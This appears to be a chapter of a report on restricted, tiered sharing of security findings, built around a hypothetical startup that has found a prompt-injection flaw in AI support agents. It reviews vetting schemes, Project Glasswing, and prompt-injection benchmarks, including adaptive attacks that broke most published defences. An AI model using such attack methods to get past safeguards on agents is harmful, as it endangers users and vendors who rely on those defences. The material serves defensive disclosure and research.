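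Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work. Companies that test other people's systems can apply for the second, and the third covers critical systems such as power grids. NTI's framework for people who release biological AI tools has four levels of risk. It recommends no checks at the lowest level and recommends collecting more information about the user at each higher level.

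| | OpenAI | Anthropic | NTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest check | Government ID and a physical security key for individuals | Government ID or business details, and a description of the work | Working email or phone number, and an affiliation |
| Strictest check | Review of the organisation | In-depth review with the US government | Proof of a specific project, such as grant documents |
| Target for a decision | None published | Two days for the lowest tier, two weeks for the second | None |
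| After a refusal | Another attempt if the system offers one | A new application after seven days | Left to whoever runs the scheme |

NTI also distinguishes between giving someone a tool and letting them use it on a server that the developer controls. For remote use, the developer can usually apply the checks for one risk level lower. For example, a user needs a specific project to download a high-risk tool, but to use it on the server, a good reason is enough. A startup can use the same rule and apply lighter checks to a business that wants its agent tested under the startup's control than to one that wants the payload.

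Unlike a startup that sends out files, the two AI companies can watch what people do with the model and cut them off. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain data for this monitoring. OpenAI's contract forbids customers from sharing their access, requires them to report suspected misuse immediately, and makes them cover third-party claims if someone uses their access in breach of the terms. OpenAI can also suspend anyone at its sole discretion. A startup can copy those contract terms, but it can't take back a file it has sent, so it has more reason than either company to vet people carefully beforehand, even though it has less money to spend on vetting.

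### What five people can afford

NTI warns that even simple registration can be hard to maintain where staff turnover is high. There are no standard licence agreements for biological AI tools, and a startup with a finding about agents probably won't find a ready-made contract either. The startup should pay a lawyer once to draft a short standard agreement and refuse to negotiate individual versions.

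A five-person firm can search public registers, make phone calls, read project descriptions and prepare marked copies. It should avoid collecting passports, because identity documents are expensive to protect and leaking them would do more harm than leaking some of the findings. If an individual has no institution the startup can call, it can pay an identity company to check them or offer to run a test instead.

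A startup can also rely on checks that others have already done. Anthropic accepts several forms of public evidence from security testing firms, such as full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams or a recent credit for finding a CVE. It asks for links to sources it can check independently, and says that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A startup can look up a membership listing in a minute.

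However, such evidence favours established organisations. A small testing firm without any of those credentials can qualify for Anthropic's second tier only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two testers with recognised certificates. A startup founded eight months ago would fail, even if its staff were excellent. NTI's interviewees had the same concern about newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. One thought a person, rather than an automated check, should evaluate what applicants send in, and NTI's checks allow a "reasonable explanation" in place of the usual proof. At this kind of review, five people reading forty applications may do better than an automated system handling thousands.

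Keeping a scheme going is harder than starting one. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) points out that universities reward researchers for open releases and give them little credit for managed access, while the maintenance costs continue for years. A startup has a similar problem once the publicity is over. For a startup without an endowment like the one Microsoft gave IBBIS, the cheapest solution is to set an early date for closing the restricted tier and making most of the material public.

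### Why should anyone believe the startup?

Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* describes the programme's membership rules as objective and measurable, but reserves Microsoft's right to decide "in its sole discretion". OpenAI and Anthropic keep similar powers. Large companies can do this because people already need their products. A little-known startup may gain more by giving up some of that discretion.

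The startup should publish its criteria before it announces the finding, so that nobody can accuse it of writing them to fit the applicants. The criteria should state what each tier contains, what evidence it requires and what leads to an automatic refusal. The startup should be careful about borrowing rules from MAPP, which excludes companies that sell tools for attacking networks or applications, including tools for authorised testing. In agent security, that rule would exclude much of the field and quite possibly the startup itself. The startup could instead use a narrower rule that requires applicants to promise not to put the technique into any product during the embargo, except to protect customers.

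Publishing recipients' names is also useful. The Wire China could investigate MAPP's membership because Microsoft lists its partners. A public list might attract thieves during the embargo, so the startup could give it to an outside reviewer at first and publish it when the embargo ends.

**Conflicts of interest.** Microsoft sells its own security software, but MAPP still gives early details to companies that compete with it. A startup that sells protection for agents should also accept applications from its competitors, who may be able to protect more systems than it can. Because the startup would lose a commercial advantage by sharing with them, the reviewer, rather than its staff, should decide every request from a competitor, customer or investor. The startup should also promise not to sell to recipients during the embargo, and it should fix the publication date before speaking to journalists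 so that the date isn't moved to suit a product launch.

Keeping the salesperson away from the applications helps a little. But in a company of five, everyone probably owns shares and works closely together, so internal separation won't convince many outsiders.

The reviewer needs enough technical knowledge to understand the finding and no stake in the company. A flat fee, paid in advance, is better than a fee per approval. The startup still chooses and pays the reviewer, which is a weakness. It can reduce the problem by naming the reviewer publicly and agreeing in writing that they may overrule its approvals and rejections and may announce their resignation if they leave.

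OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain what caused it. Withholding the explanation makes some sense, because details would teach dishonest applicants what to fake. But even well-funded companies make mistakes, and OpenAI had to withdraw some users' access after a technical error of its own and ask them to reapply. A startup could give each refused applicant a general reason, such as "we could not confirm your employer", and let the reviewer hear one appeal.

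The startup should log every decision with the date, the type of applicant, the reason, the time taken and whether the applicant was a customer. The reviewer should see the whole log, and the public should see totals. With only a few dozen applicants, even totals can identify people, so the categories need to be broad. If the startup approved most of its customers and hardly anyone else, the reviewer would know which files to check for favouritism. The pattern alone wouldn't prove it, since customers may be more likely to run the affected agents.

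### Proving what was known when

A vendor and a researcher may later disagree about who knew what on which day. The startup can protect itself with a hash, the short fingerprint of a file. It writes down the finding, *m*, adds a long random number, *r*, and publishes

*h* = H(*r*, *m*)

where H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. Nobody can work backwards from *h* to the finding. When the embargo ends, the startup publishes *r* and *m*, and anyone can run the function and check that the result matches.

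The random number is necessary because some entries are easy to guess. Without it, someone who wanted to know whether the startup had refused a particular university could guess the entry, hash it and compare the result with *h*. The startup also has to post *h* somewhere it can't quietly edit, such as a public mailing list, because a date on its own website proves very little.

A hash proves that a file existed by a certain time, but not that the attack worked or that the startup discovered it. A dishonest startup could publish hashes of several contradictory claims and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. To prevent this, a startup can number its entries and promise to reveal all of them by a fixed date, except for payloads that are still dangerous, which the reviewer can check privately.

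The method works for decisions as well as findings. Hashing is free, so the startup can hash its criteria, each day's log and every package it sends. If a vendor acknowledges the hash of the report it received on 3 June, it can't easily claim in August that the report left out the important part.

### Recipients in other countries

An honest, competent applicant may still be legally unable to keep a finding secret. Since 2021 China has required companies to report software vulnerabilities to its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. According to research by Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, the Ministry of State Security can see those reports. An NDA with a foreign startup won't override this duty. It's less clear how the duty applies to a flaw in someone else's product that a company has learned about in confidence. It's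 also unclear whether a way of fooling a language model counts as a vulnerability. A startup would need advice from a Chinese lawyer.

MAPP asks every applicant to disclose any obligation to report vulnerabilities to third parties. This is better than asking where the applicant comes from, because it also covers contracts with governments elsewhere. Giving a general description shortly before publication, as Microsoft does, suits security companies that only need to write a detection rule, but a Chinese vendor whose own agent has the flaw needs the details to repair it. Excluding that vendor would leave its customers unprotected, while telling it may mean telling the Chinese government within two days. One compromise is to tell the vendor after the others have finished their repairs, but early enough for it to fix its own product before publication.

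Export rules are a separate problem. American rules that exempt published research may not exempt details that someone has deliberately held back, as the scientists in the H5N1 dispute found. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. The American controls on hacking tools make an exception for disclosing vulnerabilities, but a lawyer would have to judge whether it covers a particular finding about agents. Sharing a program that generates attacks seems more likely to cause export problems than sharing a description of a technique.

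Sanctions are easier to check, because governments publish searchable lists. Huawei and Qihoo 360 lost their places in MAPP after the US imposed export controls on them. The startup should repeat the search before each release of material, since a company can be sanctioned after it passes an earlier check.

### Forty requests

Suppose the startup with the leaking support agents has hired a fifth person. It has already told the three affected vendors, the developers of their models and one government institute. It then publishes its notice, and within a week forty other people ask for more detail. The operations manager handles the applications, the lead researcher judges technical need, and an outside reviewer decides any case that involves a conflict of interest. The numbers and time limits here are illustrative.

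| Who asks | Requests | Who decides | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 4 | Operations manager | 4 hours | All get the public notice and a redacted demonstration |
| People the startup can't identify | 4 | Operations manager | 24 hours | All refused after one chance to send evidence |
| Businesses that use support agents | 12 | Operations manager | 24 hours | All get instructions and the offer of a test |
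| Other agent vendors and model developers | 5 | Lead researcher | 48 hours | Four get the technique and any payloads that work on their products; one goes to a coordinator |
| Competing security companies | 5 | Outside reviewer | 72 hours | Three get the technique, one is refused, one withdraws |
| Academic and independent researchers | 8 | Lead researcher | 72 hours | Two get the technique; six wait for publication |
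| Foreign government agencies | 2 | A coordinator | Passed on within 24 hours | The coordinator decides |

The limits are in working hours, except that someone checks the inbox every day for evidence of attacks in progress.

The twelve businesses don't get the technique because each runs only one or two agents. In the earlier calculation, adding a recipient that protected fewer than about one system in 400 did more harm than good. Four of the twelve are the startup's customers, but they wait for their tests in the order they applied, like everyone else, and will probably complain to the salesperson about it.

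The reviewer refuses one security company because it won't promise to keep the technique out of its attack-testing product. Another withdraws when it sees the contract. Two of the researchers have funded projects on defences that could help vendors before the 90 days are over. The others have reasonable interests, but these can wait. If an applicant has worked with someone at the startup, the reviewer makes the decision instead of the lead researcher.

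Nine applicants therefore receive restricted material. If each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year (the invented rate used earlier), they add about a 4% chance of a leak over 90 days. Giving it to all forty applicants would add about an 18% chance.

The work might take this long:

| Task | Time for each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sorting | 10 minutes | 40 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
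| Identity, affiliation and sanctions checks | 45 minutes | 20 | 15 hours |
| Reading stated needs and calling references | 30 minutes | 18 | 9 hours |
| Contracts and marked copies | 1 hour | 9 | 9 hours |
| Tests for businesses | 2 hours | 12 | 24 hours |

That comes to about 64 hours, nearly a third of a working week for the whole company. The reviewer would spend about four more hours on the five security companies and perhaps three appeals. The tests take more time than any other task, so a startup that can't automate them may have to limit them to the businesses with the most customers at risk.

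The startup can manage this once. It should decide in advance when it will stop trying and pass the work to a coordinator such as CERT/CC:

- More than 20 applications are waiting for full checks, or decisions are running a week late.
- The flaw turns out to affect more than ten vendors.
- A government asks for the material, or a recipient may have a legal duty to pass it on.
- The reviewer resigns or has a conflict, and nobody suitable can take over within two days.
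- Someone leaks the technique or starts using it.

In the last case, the startup should warn the public without waiting for the coordinator, since attackers already have the technique. In the others, it should ask beforehand what kinds of case the coordinator accepts. The independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would suit this work, but it's still only a proposal, and CERT/CC isn't obliged to vet a startup's applicants. CERT/CC also normally publishes after 45 days, half the embargo the startup promised its recipients, so the contracts should say from the beginning that a handover may bring the publication date forward.

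## Does restricted sharing delay defensive work?

Only nine of the forty people who wrote to the startup received restricted material. Six researchers had to wait 90 days for publication, and one of them might have used that time to find a defence. The startup could accurately log all six applications as handled on time, and nobody would find out whether the wait had delayed a defence.

Secrecy can slow defenders down. Developers can't repair a flaw they haven't heard about, as FreeBSD's found with Spectre and Meltdown. Outside researchers can't reproduce a result they can't see, so errors may go uncorrected for longer. People who build defences may test them on old public attacks because the new ones are private. Even applicants who are eventually given access have to wait for approval. A dispute over secrecy can also stop the research itself, as happened with H5N1, where a moratorium lasted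 a year.

Restricted sharing can also speed up defensive work. A vendor may get the full details well before anyone would have published them, as Microsoft's security partners do. A private channel may attract reports from researchers who, like ROI AI, don't want their findings published immediately, though nobody seems to have measured how many more reports this brings in.

### What open attack data did for defences

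If secrecy about attacks hinders defences, defences built on public attacks should do well. Researchers have had two large public resources to work with.

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich and a partner company released in 2024, is a simulated environment for testing agents. It has 97 tasks, such as handling email or booking travel, and 629 test cases that combine those tasks with prompt injections. Users can add their own attacks and defences. It came with some simple defences. One repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and another makes the agent choose its tools before it reads anything an attacker could have written.

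Other teams then used AgentDojo to test more ambitious defenses. In CaMeL, from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, a model writes a program based only on the user's request. Text the agent reads later can supply values to the program but can't add steps. A false value, such as an invented approval for a refund, could still make the program take the wrong action.

The other resource is a collection of attacks from a public contest. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, in which 839 people tried to make an email assistant act without its user's permission. The organisers protected the assistant with various defences, and contestants could keep adjusting their emails until one worked. The organisers published all of the roughly 208,000 different submissions, whereas Gray Swan released only 95 attacks from its own contest.

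Despite this openness, many defences turned out to be weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by tailoring attacks to each one, using automated search and human testers. They broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The designers had mostly tested against fixed sets of attacks, or weak automated ones that took no account of the defence.

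Later results fit this pattern. Sahar Abdelnabi, who helped run the LLMail-Inject contest, co-authored the 2026 study in which an email assistant resisted almost every attack in a fixed set but failed against nearly all the adaptive ones. Claude Opus 5 has done much better, but in a test that allowed only 15 attempts, and a real attacker can make many more.

Defenders can rely on outdated attacks even when nothing is secret. Nasr and colleagues needed access to the defences and somewhere to run them, and neither requires anyone to publish a dangerous payload. A researcher who withholds payloads but releases the test environment, as Gray Swan did, probably hinders other defenders fairly little. Withholding a new technique hinders them more, because a tester who has never heard of it may not think to try it. Keeping a defence secret can also do harm, because outsiders are then less likely to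 discover that it fails.

### Early access for some defenders

The largest recent test of restricted access involves ordinary software flaws. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it wouldn't release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Selected organisations would use it to repair important software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered these organisations up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

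Access widened in stages:

| 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | The launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, once they met security requirements |
| Early June | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |
| September | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which got a later model, Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers |

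The June group added power, water and healthcare organisations, among others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and that for most members it could affect more than 100 million people. This resembles the earlier calculation's rule of favouring recipients who protect many systems, and it leaves out nearly every small organisation. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need tools this powerful.

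The October tiers offer very unequal access. Existing Glasswing members moved to the tier with the fewest safeguards. In a test on 50 cyberattack tasks, the lowest tier's safeguards blocked 46 and the middle tier's blocked none, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The difference is intentional, but a newcomer in the lowest tier gets much less access than an early partner did.

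### What Glasswing found and fixed

Partners quickly found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By October Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities found between April and July, based on a survey of some of its partners. That figure doesn't show how many of the flaws the partners had fixed.

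There is more information about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks these findings, and on 2 November the totals were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
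| Patched | 629 |

The rows don't form a simple sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without outside review. Only 1,862 reports had gone through that review, so as many as 4,147 confirmed findings had not reached a maintainer. Other people had already reported some of these, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real flaws were waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them.

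About 12% of the reported flaws had a patch, up from 6% (97 of 1,596) in an earlier count given in Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The number of reports more than tripled between the two counts.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, thinks even these figures are too high. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Garrity found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings that accompanies the dashboard. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch before it publishes details. But there was already a gap in September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in the ledger and the dashboard gave 421.

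Garrity's September analysis also contains direct evidence that withholding a finding can waste effort. Developers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. Those flaws did no known harm, but an attacker could also have found them independently. In his earlier review, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity noted ten undisclosed findings that were already past Anthropic's own 90-day limit.

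Secrecy also made the project harder to check. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the low number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust it instead of releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Partners could have offered independent evidence, but confidentiality agreements at first barred them from sharing their findings. Anthropic relaxed that rule in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

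### Who had to wait

CISA helps the operators of banks, power plants and other essential services decide which threats to deal with first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that two weeks after Mythos Preview launched, CISA still had no access to it, although the National Security Agency was using it. In June, Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that CISA had received access about a week earlier, but that the White House had not set clear rules for using the model. By early July, CISA was reportedly using it to search government code for flaws, according to Asokan's *US National Cybersecurity Agency Using Anthropic’s Mythos For Bug Hunting* (2026).

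Anthropic's restrictions may not fully explain the two-month wait. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Axios couldn't establish whether turmoil inside the agency had slowed its efforts to get the model. CISA has the model but no instructions for using it, so it might not have started much sooner with earlier access.

The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). A month later, after talks with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations. If the dispute delayed access for the whole group, the cause was disagreement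 over who should have the model, not the time needed to check applicants.

ENISA's wait had at least partly a different cause. The US export order that suspended Anthropic's newest models in June cut off the agency's access, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Some of the roughly 200 organisations with the older preview kept it, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos. *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (Euronews, 2026) reported that by 27 June the US government had cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations.

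ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, after further negotiations and three months later than the first selected partners. But by then OpenAI had already given the agency access to its latest models, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

Some complaints were about fairness as much as security. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions", according to teiss' *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos*. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, so his concern was reasonable. A bank with early access can become safer than its rivals without being better run. A company that sells AI agents could gain the same advantage by learning about a shared weakness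 before its competitors.

### A restricted model is not a restricted finding

Project Glasswing restricted access to a tool for finding flaws, while flaws in open-source software went through ordinary coordinated disclosure. A company excluded from the project could still search its code with another model. But a vendor that hasn't been told about a new way to manipulate agents may not know to look for it, so exclusion could delay its defensive work much more.

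Many organisations outside Glasswing also benefited from it without having access. When Apple or Microsoft repairs its software, every customer can install the update.

Because Anthropic can cut off a partner's access, it could also accept far more recipients than the startup can. If each of 200 recipients had a 2% chance per year of leaking a technique, the rate assumed in the earlier examples, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be about 98%. Secrecy about a model is more likely to lose its value because a competitor builds an equally capable one than because of a leak, and in June Anthropic expected many companies to build one within six to 12 months.

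The Hacker News reported that attackers had exploited only two of 300 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Glasswing, but there is no comparison group to show how many they would have exploited if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. Early repair may have protected users, or attackers may have had little interest in most of these flaws.

### Delay that would have happened anyway

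To find out how much delay a restriction causes, it helps to compare two dates. Suppose a defender gets the material on day *A*, but could have started work on day *B* if the material had been public from the beginning. The restriction delayed the start by

max(0, *A* − *B*)

days. A vendor approved on day 10 whose engineers were busy until day 12 lost nothing. One whose engineers were free on day 2 lost eight days.

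Most of the wait for open-source patches in Glasswing seems to come from maintainers' lack of time rather than a lack of information. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports by November but patched only 629. By contrast, companies that used Anthropic's publicly available models on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to persuade unpaid volunteers to do the work.

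Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk, which left the maintainers to verify them. Poireault gives an example of the burden this kind of reporting can create. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing, and 19 of the first 34 he analysed were not vulnerabilities. Claude's severity ratings were little help in deciding what to read first. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories, while maintainers put only 51.3% there, according to Garrity.

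The backlog of confirmed but unreported flaws is harder to classify. Its immediate cause was a shortage of people to write and send reports, but that work is only necessary because Anthropic reports each flaw privately. Anthropic could have published the whole list in an afternoon, but that would have given attackers thousands of unpatched flaws, so some of the delay was probably worth accepting to keep them secret.

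### What to record

Anyone who runs a tiered scheme can collect most of the evidence needed to separate the two kinds of delay:

| Measure | What to write down | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first access | When the researcher confirmed the finding, when the recipient applied, when usable material arrived, and when the recipient could have started | Days lost to the restriction |
| Time to fix | When work began, when the repair was ready, and when it reached users | Days lost to the repair itself |
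| Share of affected systems covered | An estimate for each week of the embargo | How many systems depend on people who haven't been told |
| Refusals later reversed | The first decision, the new one, the reason and the days between them | What mistakes in vetting cost |

For example, suppose the startup gives its technique to one vendor on day 1, and that vendor finishes its repair on day 31. The startup refuses a second vendor on day 1 but reverses the decision on day 15, and the second vendor finishes on day 75. The second vendor finished 44 days after the first, but the refusal accounts for only 14 of those days, and only if the vendor's engineers could have started on day 1. The other 30 days come from a slower repair, which took 60 days instead of 30.

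A simple comparison of early and late recipients can mislead, because a startup will approve the best-prepared companies first, and they would probably have finished sooner anyway. When equally qualified applicants can't all go first, drawing lots for the order would make the comparison fairer. The startup could do this with the twelve businesses waiting for tests, as long as it told them beforehand. Twelve is too few for a precise measurement, but a coordinator could combine results from many findings.

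None of this covers defenders who never applied for access. Once the embargo ends, the startup should ask a sample of them when they protected themselves and whether they could have acted on the technique earlier. Their answers will be partly guesswork, and people tend to overestimate how quickly they would have acted.

Anthropic's dashboard is a useful model for some of these records. *About this dashboard* (2026) defines each stage and explains corrections, such as three totals that fell in November because many reported findings were duplicates. The ledger also includes a hash of each finding, but Garrity complained in September that Anthropic had updated it only twice, in bulk, which made some of its dates misleading. Because the dashboard tracks flaws rather than applicants, it can't show how long an organisation waited for the model or how many Anthropic turned away. The startup already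 logs how long each of its forty applications took, so it mainly needs to add the date on which each applicant could have started work.
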